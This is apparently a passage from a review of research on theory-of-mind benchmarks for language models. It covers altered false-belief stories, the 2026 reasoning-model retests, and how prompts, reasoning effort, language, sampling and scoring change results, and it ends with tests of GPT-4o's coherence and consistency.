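If the whole problem were that models don't understand transparency, as Kosinski had suggested, explaining that anyone can see inside should have helped, but it made no difference. Telling GPT-4 that Anna recognized the contents did help. This wasn't just because the added sentence made the story longer or mentioned her mind, since the last two versions also did both and helped much less.

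Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns, because the added sentence didn't make the stories more like the familiar ones. But they also say its theory of mind wasn't robust, because people don't need help to get from seeing something to knowing what it is. Keller and Eisenmann, who note that a language model has never seen a transparent bag, cite the same study as evidence that many of the errors come from a limited understanding of the physical world rather than a failure to represent beliefs.

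The results fit Pi and colleagues' interpretation better, because the text already stated the physical fact and GPT-4 failed to infer a fact about Anna's mind. But the sentence that helped most nearly gives away the answer, so the 90% result shows only that GPT-4 could use a belief once the story had more or less stated it.

The reply about physical common sense still has some merit. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 did well when someone told the character about the move and fairly well on the questions about the other person. It failed completely on the two changes that require some understanding of what a person sees when entering a room. These two changes also caused most of the trouble for reasoning models in 2026.

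### The 2026 retest

Ullman expected later models to pass his stories and declined to publish a program for generating more, because developers could train models on its output. Models could already learn from his paper, and he apologised to future researchers in a footnote.

In January 2026, de Haan and colleagues therefore published new stories based on the same principles. For example, Jake finds a see-through shoe box that contains toys but is labelled "nike shoes". In another, he is driving to Leiden and comes to a road sign he can't read.

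The researchers marked explanations as well as answers. A model got one point if both were right, and half a point if the reasoning came close or if the model changed its answer, with a proper explanation, when asked why. There were two questions for each of seven alterations, so each cell in this table is out of 2:

| Alteration | Claude, thinking | Claude, no thinking | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Grok-3-mini |
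|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See-through shoe box | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Unreadable sign | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Friend's report | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Jake wrote the label himself | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Transparent containers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "On" instead of "in" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phone call about the move | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total out of 14 | 10 | 7 | 9.5 | 9 | 9 |

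With only seven stories, the differences between the four reasoning models are too small to be meaningful, but all four did well on five of the seven alterations. These included the friend's report and the phone call, which GPT-3.5 had got wrong with high confidence. The models can't have memorised the answers, because the stories were new, though their training data may well have included descriptions of Ullman's alterations. De Haan and colleagues also wrote a story that asks about the person who moved the object, the clearest of Ullman's tests, but reported no scores for it.

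The models may have lost some points without making a mistake. One question asks which way Jake will turn his car at the sign. He can't read it, so the only sensible answer is that we can't know. GPT-5 got no points for this question.

### The flower on the suitcase

No model got any points for the story in which "on" replaces "in". Adu and Lin are in a room with a flower, a suitcase and a chest. Adu puts the flower on the chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto the suitcase and leaves for a swimming class. Adu comes back and enters the room, not knowing what happened there while he was away. The models had to say where he will look for the flower and where he thinks it is.

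The expected answer is the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view. Claude went through the events in order, noted that Adu had last seen the flower on the chest, and called the story a "classic false belief task". It concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

That answer is defensible. In Ullman's version, John looks around the room, but de Haan and colleagues left that sentence out, so they never state that Adu has seen anything besides the doorway. Asking where he will *look for* the flower also suggests that he hasn't spotted it yet. Schidelko and Rakoczy think that odd questions mislead children in a similar way. And the remark that Adu doesn't know what happened makes him sound mistaken, although he could see the flower on the suitcase and still not know how it got there.

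The suitcase is still the better answer to the question of what Adu thinks, at least once he has been in the room for a moment, because he is unlikely to miss a flower on top of a suitcase. But the ambiguity is serious enough that we can learn little from a score of zero without human scores for comparison, and de Haan and colleagues report none.

The published summary of Claude's reasoning goes straight from Adu's absence to his false belief, much as ChatGPT did with Natalie, who had never left the room. It doesn't show Claude considering whether Adu would see the flower. If Claude had considered this and decided that the story left it open, its answer would be no evidence of a problem. Such summaries don't always show what determined an answer, but this one suggests that Claude was following the usual pattern of these tests.

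De Haan and colleagues suggest that the two hardest alterations require picturing the scene, a skill people use so easily that they forget it is one, which would explain why the models failed both. However, Claude got full marks for the see-through shoe box, which depends on the same connection between transparency and knowledge. The shoe-box story states that you can see what is inside, whereas the other two leave the reader to work out what is visible. The models may therefore have trouble inferring what a story leaves unstated, whether or not that involves a mental picture.

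Pi and colleagues' method could test this. If Claude still answered "the chest" after reading that Adu looks at the suitcase and sees the flower, it would be following the familiar plot instead of the text. If it switched to the suitcase, its problem would be working out what Adu can see. GPT-3.5 failed Ullman's test even though John looked around the room, but that result may not apply to a model that is much better at nearly everything else in these stories.

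### More robust, or more able?

De Haan and colleagues conclude that training models to reason makes them more robust on theory-of-mind tasks but does not give them a fundamentally new ability. They think earlier models were often capable of answering correctly but gave wrong answers when the prompts were strange.

They rely partly on an earlier study by Yue and colleagues, which found that reasoning training helps a model find good answers more reliably, but that the original model can already reach those answers given enough attempts. Their other evidence is the difference between Claude with and without thinking. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, writes a label and then reads "nike shoes" on it. Without thinking, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box contained shoes because the label would override his memory. When asked why, it changed its answer and explained that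 Jake had just put the toys in himself.

This suggests that Claude could work out the right answer. But a model may also take "why?" as a hint that it has made a mistake, and Claude's reply began by agreeing that the question was a fair challenge. When a question has two plausible answers, a model that abandons the wrong one will usually give the other.

The follow-up question may also have exaggerated the effect of thinking. The whole three-point gap comes from six questions on which Claude got half marks without thinking and full marks with it. Claude had to explain its answer in a second reply, which could contradict the first, only when it answered without thinking. Otherwise, its reasoning summary counted as the explanation.

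De Haan and colleagues accept that Claude with thinking turned off is not the same as the model before reasoning training, which they had no access to. They propose comparing models from before and after such training by giving each one several attempts at every question. If a model has a probability *p* of answering correctly each time, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

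A model that finds the answer 10% of the time will succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 88% of the time. If training only improves reliability, the untrained model should catch up with the trained one as both get more attempts. If training adds something new, there should be questions that the untrained model almost never gets right. This comparison works badly for questions with two possible answers, because a model that guesses will be right at least once in five attempts about 97% of the time. Researchers would have to mark the reasoning too.

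The claim about robustness also needs a qualification. De Haan and colleagues cite other researchers' scores on a reworded version of ToMi. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview answered all of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones, while GPT-4o scored 38.5% on false belief and 80.5% on true belief. o1-preview had the better average, but it was much worse at recognising when a character was not mistaken, which is what most of Ullman's alterations test.

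*Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind* (Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues, 2026) also found that writing out the reasoning can reduce accuracy. The study altered false-belief tasks and compared models' answers with and without a chain of thought. Accuracy dropped steeply on the altered tasks for every model tested. A chain of thought improved accuracy overall but reduced it for some kinds of alteration. One possible reason is that writing "this is a classic false-belief task" makes a model more likely to give the classic answer.

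In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a character falsely believes that an object is in a blue container when it is in a red one, and the containers have changed places. GPT-5 did very well, giving the blue container a probability of about 100% in every condition and at every level of reasoning effort. GPT-4o sometimes chose whichever container now stood in the blue one's old position, as if the character would remember the position rather than the container.

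This shows that GPT-5 can handle an unfamiliar layout, but not that it has lost the tendency Ullman found, because the character is still mistaken and the usual answer, the original container, is still correct.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, published in February 2026, notes that researchers disagree about what false-belief tasks measure in language models. It still cites work by Ullman and by Shapira and colleagues for the finding that models fail when the tasks are changed slightly. Those papers tested models from 2023 or earlier, and newer models have come out since, including GPT-5 in 2025. Current models may handle the flower story easily. A simple test would be to give the story to them and to a group of people, with and without a sentence in which Adu sees the flower.

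## How prompts, scoring and sampling change the results

A model's score can change a great deal even when every story stays the same. It can shift when researchers ask for a chain of thought, translate the questions, remove the answer options, switch to another version of the model, or run the test again. Some of these changes move scores by ten points or more, which is as large as many of the differences papers report between models.

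### Asking who noticed what

The easiest change is to add an instruction to the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists Moghaddam and Honey's 2023 work among the early attempts to improve theory of mind with chain-of-thought prompting. Others tried perspective-taking prompts. De Haan and colleagues describe these as having the model first reduce the story to what a character knows, then answer.

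Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a procedure called Thought Tracing:

1. The model separates a character's actions from the rest of the story and writes down what the character perceived at each point.
2. It proposes four hypotheses about what the character is thinking and updates them as the story goes on.
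3. When the character does something, the model rates how likely that action would be under each hypothesis, from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The program converts the ratings into weights that add up to 1.
4. If one hypothesis dominates, the program draws four replacements from the old set in proportion to their weights, so unlikely hypotheses tend to drop out.
5. The model summarises the hypotheses for each point in the story. It then gets the story with these summaries added, and answers the question.

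The program decides whether one hypothesis dominates by calculating the effective number of hypotheses. The usual formula is 1 / Σ*w*², where the *w* are the weights. For example, if David opens the stove and the four hypotheses give this action probabilities of 90%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the weights are 0.75 for the first hypothesis and 0.083 for each of the other three. The effective number is then about 1.7, which is below the threshold of 2, so the program draws a new set of hypotheses.

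Kim and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks: BigToM, FANToM, the text version of MMToM-QA and a reworded ToMi. These are some of the scores on the reworded ToMi, in percent:

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 76.0 | 58.0 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o, Thought Tracing | 84.5 | 67.5 | 76.0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
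| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 | 67.8 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |

Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's average score by 7.5 points, but the model got much better at recognising characters' false beliefs and much worse at recognising true ones. Thought Tracing also lowered its accuracy on true beliefs, but by less.

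Most of the benefit on this test seems to come from the first step, noting what the character perceived. Leaving out these notes lowered the average by 13 to 20 points, depending on the model, while giving all the hypotheses equal weight lowered it by only 2 to 4. The models could evidently work out who had noticed what, but often didn't do so unless the procedure required it.

Thought Tracing lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score on MMToM-QA from 47% to 44%, although Kim and colleagues write that it improved every model on every benchmark. A chain of thought caused a larger drop in one case, lowering Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on BigToM from 98% to 74%. The cause may be the format of the answers, since the researchers report that the reasoning models scored significantly lower without extra formatting instructions.

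### More reasoning, worse answers?

OpenAI lets users set how much effort its reasoning models put into an answer. As effort increased, o3-mini went from getting about two thirds of both true-belief and false-belief questions right to answering nearly every question as if the character were mistaken. Its average scores barely show this change. The effect isn't general, since more effort improved o1's true-belief score by 12 points.

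Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared reasoning and ordinary models on Hi-ToM, ToMATO and ToMBench. Three of their comparisons use closely related models, and in the two Qwen ones the model is the same, with reasoning switched off or on. These are the scores in percent, with the ordinary model or mode first:

| | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
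|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 69 / 55 | 78 / 75 | 76 / 80 |
| Qwen3-8B, off / on | 56 / 48 | 71 / 65 | 67 / 73 |
| Qwen3-32B, off / on | 59 / 68 | 73 / 71 | 75 / 78 |

Reasoning appears to help models on ToMBench but hurt them on ToMATO. On Hi-ToM, OpenAI's o3 scored 84% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69% at its highest.

Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation makes models worse at theory of mind, but their output limit may also explain the results. Where they could, they limited output to 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM were mostly 8,000 to 10,000 characters long, which is close to that limit at roughly four characters per token, so many of them may be chains of thought that were cut off before reaching an answer. When the researchers instead stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48% to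 71%. We would expect this increase if the model had usually worked out the answer but not had room to give it, but the increase also fits the researchers' explanation. Counting the unfinished responses would help to decide between the two.

Even without a limit, a link between length and error wouldn't prove that length causes error, because hard questions take longer. In Kim and colleagues' tests, reasoning models wrote more before wrong answers than before right ones on the reworded ToMi, but not on MMToM-QA. *Agentic Large Language Models* says the two studies together suggest that the structure of the reasoning matters and its quantity doesn't. The evidence is better for the claim about structure than for the claim about quantity.

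Removing the answer options also had a large effect. Hi-ToM questions can list fifteen containers as options. When Gong and colleagues removed the list and had models name the container themselves, DeepSeek-R1 improved from 55% to 69% and Qwen3-8B with reasoning from 48% to 63%, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 56% to 51%. Qwen3-8B therefore scored lower with reasoning than without it when the options were listed, but higher when they were removed. The researchers think that reasoning models look for a justification for each option instead of working forward from the story. Checking fifteen options also uses more tokens, so the token limit may be partly responsible here too.

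The researchers also hid the answer options until the model had finished reasoning, which helped on Hi-ToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench. One ToMBench question asks why a girl smiles at another girl on a playground. It has many sensible answers, so a model reasoning without seeing the options may settle on one that isn't listed.

### The same questions in five languages

If a model works out what characters believe, it shouldn't matter much whether the story is in German or Japanese. *XToM* (Chan, Yim and colleagues, 2025) uses 300 items from each of ToMi, FANToM and NegotiationToM, which GPT-4o translated from English into Chinese, German, French and Japanese. Three people per language corrected the translations. *XToM* also replaces names like Kailey with "Person 1" to keep English names from affecting the results. The scores here are from the June 2025 preprint; the paper appeared at ACL,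 a major conference on language technology, in July 2026.

These are the percentages of correct answers to the belief questions from FANToM:

| Model | English | Chinese | German | French | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54 | 48 | 47 | 57 | 59 |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 73 | 60 | 68 | 71 | 72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59 | 55 | 48 | 53 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76 | 84 | 83 | 82 | 83 |
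| DeepSeek-R1, told to think step by step | 67 | 65 | 66 | 67 | 67 |

GPT-4o scored highest in Japanese, while Llama scored lowest in Japanese and DeepSeek-R1 scored lowest in English. CogToM's scores in Chinese and English were nearly the same, but an average over many models can hide such differences between models when they run in opposite directions.

With 318 belief questions per language, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 8 points between two languages if their results were independent. GPT-4o's 12-point spread exceeds that, although it is the largest of ten possible comparisons. DeepSeek-R1's four scores outside English are practically identical.

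GPT-4o's accuracy on factual questions about the same conversations varied by only 4 points, from 88% to 92%. Chan and colleagues infer that models understand all five languages well but can't consistently reason about minds in them. The high factual scores support the conclusion that poor reading can't explain most of the errors. The comparison of spreads is less convincing, because scores near 90% have less room to vary than scores near 50%.

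DeepSeek-R1 already reasons before it answers, and adding "let's think step by step" to the prompt lowered its score by 8 to 19 points (last row of the table).

Some of the other numbers look like copying errors. Qwen3-235B has the same six scores in English and Chinese, to the decimal. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, reportedly rose from 25% to 86% in Chinese with chain of thought, but stayed at or below 31% in English, German and French.

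Chan and colleagues also checked for contamination in each language. They asked GPT-4o for an example from ToMi a hundred times, and its answer matched the benchmark 36 times in English and 9 times in French. A model may therefore have an advantage on ToMi in English that is unrelated to how well it speaks the language. Neither GPT-4o nor DeepSeek-R1 reproduced anything from FANToM or NegotiationToM.

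### Newer versions of the same model

Newer versions of a model do not always score higher on false-belief tasks than older ones. In *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Aoshima and Akiyama (2025) tested eleven small models from the Llama, Phi and Mistral series, released between July 2023 and October 2024. Reading comprehension improved over time in all three series. False-belief scores tended to rise in the Mistral series and fall in the Llama series, and in the Phi series they fell on one of the two tasks.

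Instead of counting right answers, the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the right letter:

score = *p*(right letter) / [*p*(A) + *p*(B)]

These are the scores of the Llama versions trained to follow instructions:

| Model | Reading | Unaware character | Deceived character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (July 2023) | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3 8B (April 2024) | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
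| Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

A score of 0.5 means no preference, so all three models favoured the wrong answer on both false-belief tasks. In one item, Emily puts a jar of peanut butter in her shopping cart. The batch has been recalled because of an allergen that isn't on the label. The model must predict whether she will pay for the jar or report it to the manager. She can't know about the recall, so the correct answer is that she will pay. A model that favours the other answer may be failing to separate the information in the prompt from what Emily knows, or it may just favour answers that describe responsible behaviour.

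Aoshima and Akiyama also compared five models before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In all five, reading scores rose by 0.05 to 0.29 and scores for deceived characters fell by 0.05 to 0.16. This would fit the idea that assistants learn to favour responsible behaviour, but they did not test it.

The scores reflect the probability that a model gave to the right letter, so they are not comparable with ordinary accuracy. A model that gave the right letter a probability of 55% on every question would score only 0.55, but would get every question right if it always picked the likelier letter. The models also had to answer immediately, without any reasoning. The researchers' "true belief" task is a set of 20 reading questions, such as which room a stethoscope was in at the beginning, so it can't show whether models attribute mistaken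 beliefs to well-informed characters. The study is good evidence that a newer version can do worse on a particular test, but weak evidence about much larger models or models from 2026.

### Forty tasks, three runs

A model can also pass a test once and fail it the next time. Juneja and colleagues ran Gemini-Pro three times on EnactToM's standard tasks, and it succeeded 39.2% of the time. It solved 62.5% of the tasks at least once (Pass@3) and 12.5% all three times (Pass^3).

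Suppose every task were equally hard, so that Gemini-Pro had a 39.2% chance of success in each run. Then

Pass@3 = 1 − (1 − 0.392)³ ≈ 77.5%

Pass^3 = 0.392³ ≈ 6.0%

The real Pass@3 is lower and the real Pass^3 is higher, so the tasks must differ in difficulty. The published percentages fit 40 tasks and 120 runs, 47 of them successful. The model solved 25 tasks at least once, including 5 that it solved all three times. Those 5 account for 15 successes, which leaves 32 for the other 20 tasks, so the model must have solved 12 of them twice and 8 once.

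| Successes in three runs | Tasks | Expected if equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 8 | 17.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.4 |

Gemini-Pro apparently solves some tasks fairly dependably and others almost never, but three runs are too few to tell which. If it solves a task 70% of the time, it will succeed in all three runs about 34% of the time. If it solves a task 30% of the time, it will fail all three just as often.

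Differences between tasks also make the average less certain than it looks. Juneja and colleagues give it a standard error of 4.5 points, which treats the 120 runs as independent. But repeated runs of the same task provide less information than runs of different tasks. Calculated from the 40 task averages, the standard error is about 5.7 points, which widens the 95% margin from 9 points either way to 11.

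The zeros on the hard set still allow a true Pass^3 of up to about 7%. This limit is the solution of

(1 − *p*)⁴⁰ = 0.05

With 150 tasks instead of 40, the limit would be about 2%.

Which of the three numbers matters most depends on what the model is for. Juneja and colleagues emphasise Pass^3 because they want coordination to be reproducible, and regard one success in three as luck. That makes sense for a household robot. If the worry is that a model might deceive someone, one success may be enough, so Pass@3 is more relevant. The choice also affects comparisons between models. Gemini-Flash's average was only 3 points higher than Gemini-Pro's, but its Pass^3 was nearly twice as high, at 22.5%, a difference of four tasks.

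More runs would be cheap. Running one task once cost about $0.26 with GPT-5.4, the most expensive model, so running all 300 tasks ten times would cost less than $800.

Many researchers set the temperature to zero to make runs agree, but de Haan and colleagues note that many reasoning models don't let users set it. Claude was the only model in their study whose reasoning they could switch off entirely. XToM used a temperature of 1 for GPT-4o, 0.5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.2 for the Mistral models, so the settings could explain part of the difference between models in that study.

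Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee matching scores. Gong and colleagues did so wherever they could, but they report two Hi-ToM scores for Qwen3-32B without reasoning or a chain of thought, 58.6% in one comparison and 52.5% in another. A different prompt may explain the difference. The model scored 64.7% with a chain of thought, an improvement of about 6 or 12 points depending on which score is the baseline.

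### Which people, and doing what?

Human scores vary for some of the same reasons, and researchers' choices also raise or lower them. For example, Slater and colleagues tested only people who had passed two practice tasks, while many of Moore and colleagues' participants may not have understood the instructions. If 60% of recruits understand a task and get 90% of it right, while the rest get 30%, the human score is 66% without screening and 90% with perfect screening.

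Both numbers are valid, since the first covers all participants and the second covers only those who understood the task. But a comparison with models should treat people and models alike. If researchers exclude people who misunderstood the task, they should also try to fix the prompt for a model that misunderstood it, as Kim and colleagues did with their formatting instructions.

Combining answers raises the human score as well. NegotiationToM and PersuasiveToM both used the majority vote of three students. If each student independently gets 80% of the questions right, then for questions with two options the majority is right

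0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90%

of the time. A model that scored 85% would then beat every one of the students and still count as below human level.

### Faulty judges and faulty answer keys

When answers are in free text, researchers often have another language model mark them. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of right answers but also 15% of wrong ones. If *p* is the true share of right answers, the reported score is

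0.95*p* + 0.15(1 − *p*)

A model that is right 20% of the time gets a score of 31%, and one that is right 80% of the time gets 79%. The judge's errors shrink the gap between the models from 60 points to 48, almost entirely by raising the weaker model's score.

Juneja and colleagues used two models to judge the quality of new tasks, and each model missed a different kind of flaw. GPT-5.2 rarely flagged tasks in which an agent's private information gave away the strategy, while Kimi-K2.5 let through tasks whose special rules made no difference. The researchers required both models to approve each task, which works when the two have different weaknesses but can't catch a mistake that both make.

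Errors in the answer key have a similar effect. If the key is wrong on 10% of the questions in a two-option test, a model that answers every question correctly will score 90%, and any model that scores higher must have given some of the same wrong answers as the key.

BigToM, whose stories GPT-4 wrote, shows how common bad items can be. Kim and colleagues had 510 people answer 600 of its items, with an average of about thirteen answers per item. On one type of true-belief question, agreement averaged only 68%. The researchers found that many low-agreement items had incoherent stories or debatable answers, and they kept only the 249 items with more than 90% agreement.

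That rule probably removed good questions too. With thirteen answers, an item is kept only if at most one person disagrees. If careful people make mistakes 10% of the time, a good item has about a 38% chance of being removed, and harder items are the most likely to be removed.

The remaining items no longer separate the models. GPT-4o scored 98% on them without special prompting, and all the reasoning models scored between 93% and 99%. We can't tell how much of these high scores is because the questions are now correct and how much is because they are easy. This version of BigToM is still useful for detecting a model that fails badly, but not for identifying the best one.

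EnactToM avoids this problem by adding harder tasks as models improve, but this means scores from different years can't be compared. Juneja and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the old tasks as well, so that researchers can check whether later models still solve them.

### What a paper should report

For someone else to be able to repeat a result, a paper should give at least the following:

- **The exact model and date.** "GPT-4" is not enough when Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, released three months apart, score 0.20 and 0.34 on the same questions.
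- **The full prompt in every language used,** including formatting instructions and the order of the options.
- **The settings,** above all temperature, reasoning effort and the limit on output. If a model doesn't allow one of these to be set, the paper should mention it.
- **Unfinished and unreadable answers,** with their number and how they were scored. Counting them as wrong is defensible, but they should also appear separately, because an answer that was cut off is no evidence of a mistaken idea about someone's mind.
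- **Results for each question and each run,** so that others can calculate Pass@3, Pass^3 and a proper margin of error, and notice rows that someone has copied twice.
- **True and false beliefs separately.** Without the separate scores, nobody could see what more effort did to o3-mini.
- **How people took the test:** who was excluded and why, what they saw on the screen, and whether the human score is an average or a majority vote.
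- **How the answers were checked,** including how often a model used as a judge agrees with people, and the rule for dropping items. Researchers should fix that rule before they see how the models do.

Most of this would fit in an appendix and a data file. It matters most for models available only through a company's servers, because the company may withdraw a version, and then nobody can rerun the test.

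## Whether one consistent model of minds lies behind the answers

People apply the same general knowledge about minds to every story they read, whether it is about marbles or office politics. They assume that someone who looks at a thing usually knows about it, and that people act on their beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong and will go to some trouble to get what they want. Language models may have no such stable knowledge and may instead put each answer together from cues in the prompt. That would explain why their scores can change when the prompt includes a list of options or the story moves from a hotel to a wedding.

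*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022) offers two possible explanations for how some models could pick out what a speaker really meant. The models might rely on low-level cues in the language, in which case people might partly rely on them too. Or the models might have learned to represent mental states, at least roughly, because doing so helps them predict the large amount of text that describes beliefs, emotions and desires.

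### Matching people's answers or their reasoning

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) argues that researchers disagree about whether models have theory of mind largely because they are asking two different questions. One is whether a model attributes the same mental states as people do when given the same action, and the other is whether it uses the same computation to do so. Most of the optimistic studies address the first question and most of the sceptical ones address the second, so both groups can be right.

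Their example is a program that answers multiplication problems by looking them up in a table. Whenever it fails on a problem, someone adds that problem to the table, so its score keeps rising even though it never learns to multiply. Hu and colleagues worry that companies may improve their models in the same way, by training them on the test items they failed. They therefore recommend testing open models, which stay the same after release.

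They also imagine an engineer who programs a robot to touch its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, which psychologists use to check whether children and animals recognise themselves. Passing doesn't show that the robot recognises itself or that the test is useless for children. The same reasoning resolves a dilemma that Hu and colleagues find in Kosinski's work, that either language models have theory of mind or the classic tasks never measured it.

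The question about computations is harder to answer because psychologists don't agree on what people do. On the classic view, people have a theory of how mental states cause actions, and they use it to infer the mental states behind the actions they see. Others think people imagine being in the other person's place, or read mental states more or less directly from visible features. A model could therefore work exactly as people do without having anything like a theory, or it could have a theory that is nothing like ours.

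Sohail and colleagues fitted competing formulas to players' choices in the inspection game to infer how the players made them. One formula assumes that the player learns which choices have been rewarded and ignores the opponent, another that the player tracks what the opponent has done, and a third that the player also anticipates how their own choices will influence the opponent. The third fitted the human players best. The researchers found signs of this kind of reasoning in language models too, though to very different degrees, and GPT-5 changed how many steps ahead it reasoned depending on its opponent. But the best-fitting formula is only the best of those compared, and a player who follows some other rule may make much the same choices.

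### Fruit in a box and films at a festival

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, take the word "theory" literally. A theory of mind, they argue, should have three properties:

- It is **coherent** if it combines beliefs, desires and costs in a systematic way to predict what someone will do.
- It is **abstract** if it works the same way when the surface details change.
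- It is **consistent** if its explanations of actions fit its predictions of actions.

A theory can be abstract and consistent and still be wrong about people, so a model can meet both requirements even if it thinks differently from us.

To test them, the researchers invented two small worlds with the same logic:

| | Fruit | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Easy option | A closed box next to Jason | A film that starts in 5 minutes |
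| Costly option | A covered basket about 50 steps away | A film that starts in 90 minutes |
| What each may contain | Apples, oranges or both | Action, romance or both |
| Why he can't check | He can't see inside | He doesn't speak the language |

Jason's beliefs about the two options may be wrong, and he likes at least one of the two fruits or genres. The films last two hours, so he can't see both. In each world, the researchers gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations of what Jason believes, what he likes and what is really there, and recorded the probability it assigned to each choice.

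Suppose Jason likes apples and dislikes oranges, and thinks the box contains only oranges and the basket only apples, so he should cross the room to the basket. In the matching film story, he likes action and dislikes romance, and thinks the early film is a romance and the late one an action film, so he should wait for the late film. A model that applies the same theory to both stories should be about equally confident in both answers.

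GPT-4o looked fairly coherent. In both worlds, its predictions agreed better with a simple program that accounts for beliefs, desires and costs than with versions that leave some of these out. However, few of the questions require all three. Jason should choose the basket only if he thinks the box contains nothing he likes and the basket contains something he likes. That is true of 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, so "the box" is the right answer 85% of the time.

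Abstractness was a bigger problem. These are the correlations between GPT-4o's answers in the two worlds:

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| What Jason will do | 0.48 | 0.41–0.56 |
| What he believes | 0.78 | 0.68–0.85 |
| What he likes | 0.18 | 0.09–0.27 |
| What he believes and likes | 0.39 | 0.20–0.57 |

A model with a single abstract theory should score close to 1 on all four.

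A correlation of 0.48 is compatible with a good deal of agreement. For example, a model might always pick the right container but get only one right of the four film stories in which Jason should wait. Its choices in the two worlds would match in 24 of the 27 combinations, or 89%, but their correlation would be 0.47. This is only an illustration, since GPT-4o gave probabilities instead of plain choices, but it shows how a model could do well whenever the easy option is right and fail only when Jason's beliefs and desires give him a reason to make an effort.

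The two worlds are also less equivalent to a sensible reader than to the program. Walking 50 steps takes almost no effort, whereas choosing the later film means waiting another 85 minutes. Muchovej and colleagues suspect that this change from effort to time is why GPT-4o agreed less with their program about films. People might well treat the two worlds differently too, but the comparison is with a program's rules, not with human answers.

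For five of the nine combinations of beliefs, Jason should open the box regardless of what he likes. Seeing him open it then reveals nothing about his tastes, so a model answering the desire questions can only rely on how many people like oranges or romantic films. Those two numbers need not be the same, which may partly explain the very low correlation on desires.

### From actions back to mental states

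To test consistency, the researchers asked GPT-4o to infer Jason's mental states from his actions. They then compared its answers with what its own predictions implied, using Bayes' rule:

*P*(*m* | *a*, *n*) ∝ *P*(*a*, *n* | *m*) *P*(*m*)

Here *m* is the mental state to infer, *a* is what Jason did, and *n* is the information the model already has about his other mental states.

Take the Jason who thinks that there are oranges in the box and apples in the basket, and suppose that he walks to the basket. What does he like? If his tastes have no effect on his beliefs, we only need to know how likely he would be to walk there with each possible taste. The middle column of this table contains invented predictions, and the last column follows from them if all three tastes are equally common:

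| Jason likes | Chance that he walks to the basket | Implied probability of this taste |
|---|---|---|
| Only apples | 90% | 88% |
| Both fruits | 10% | 10% |
| Only oranges | 2% | 2% |

If a model made these predictions, its explanation for the walk should be that Jason likes only apples. The answer that he probably likes both would contradict the predictions, and we can tell this without knowing what Jason really likes.

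GPT-4o's explanations were far from fully matching its predictions in either world. A more lenient check accepts any explanation from which the model predicts the original action. In the example, "he likes only apples" would pass because the model predicts that such a person walks to the basket, while "he likes both" would fail. GPT-4o fell short of a perfect score on this check too.

Even a perfect reasoner might fall short of it, however. The desire questions pair both actions with every set of beliefs, including pairings that make no sense. If Jason thinks that the box next to him contains both fruits, nothing about his tastes can explain why he would walk to the basket. By the researchers' own rules, the action has no explanation in 45 of the 162 desire questions, so the highest possible score would be 72% unless they excluded those cases, which they don't mention doing. Their conclusion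 that GPT-4o's predictions and explanations are "unrelated" is therefore too strong, although failing the Bayesian check still counts against GPT-4o.

These results come from one model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which the researchers tested in November 2024. They predict that other models will fail in a similar way, because models have trouble working out causes from statistical patterns. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a newer model. Reasoning models have since done better on altered stories, and they could plausibly do much better on such a simple puzzle. Muchovej and colleagues plan to turn their method into an open-source test, which would make these predictions easy to check.

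### What Mary knows, will do and should have done

*SimpleToM* by Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tests whether a model's answers about a single story fit together. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must say whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable.

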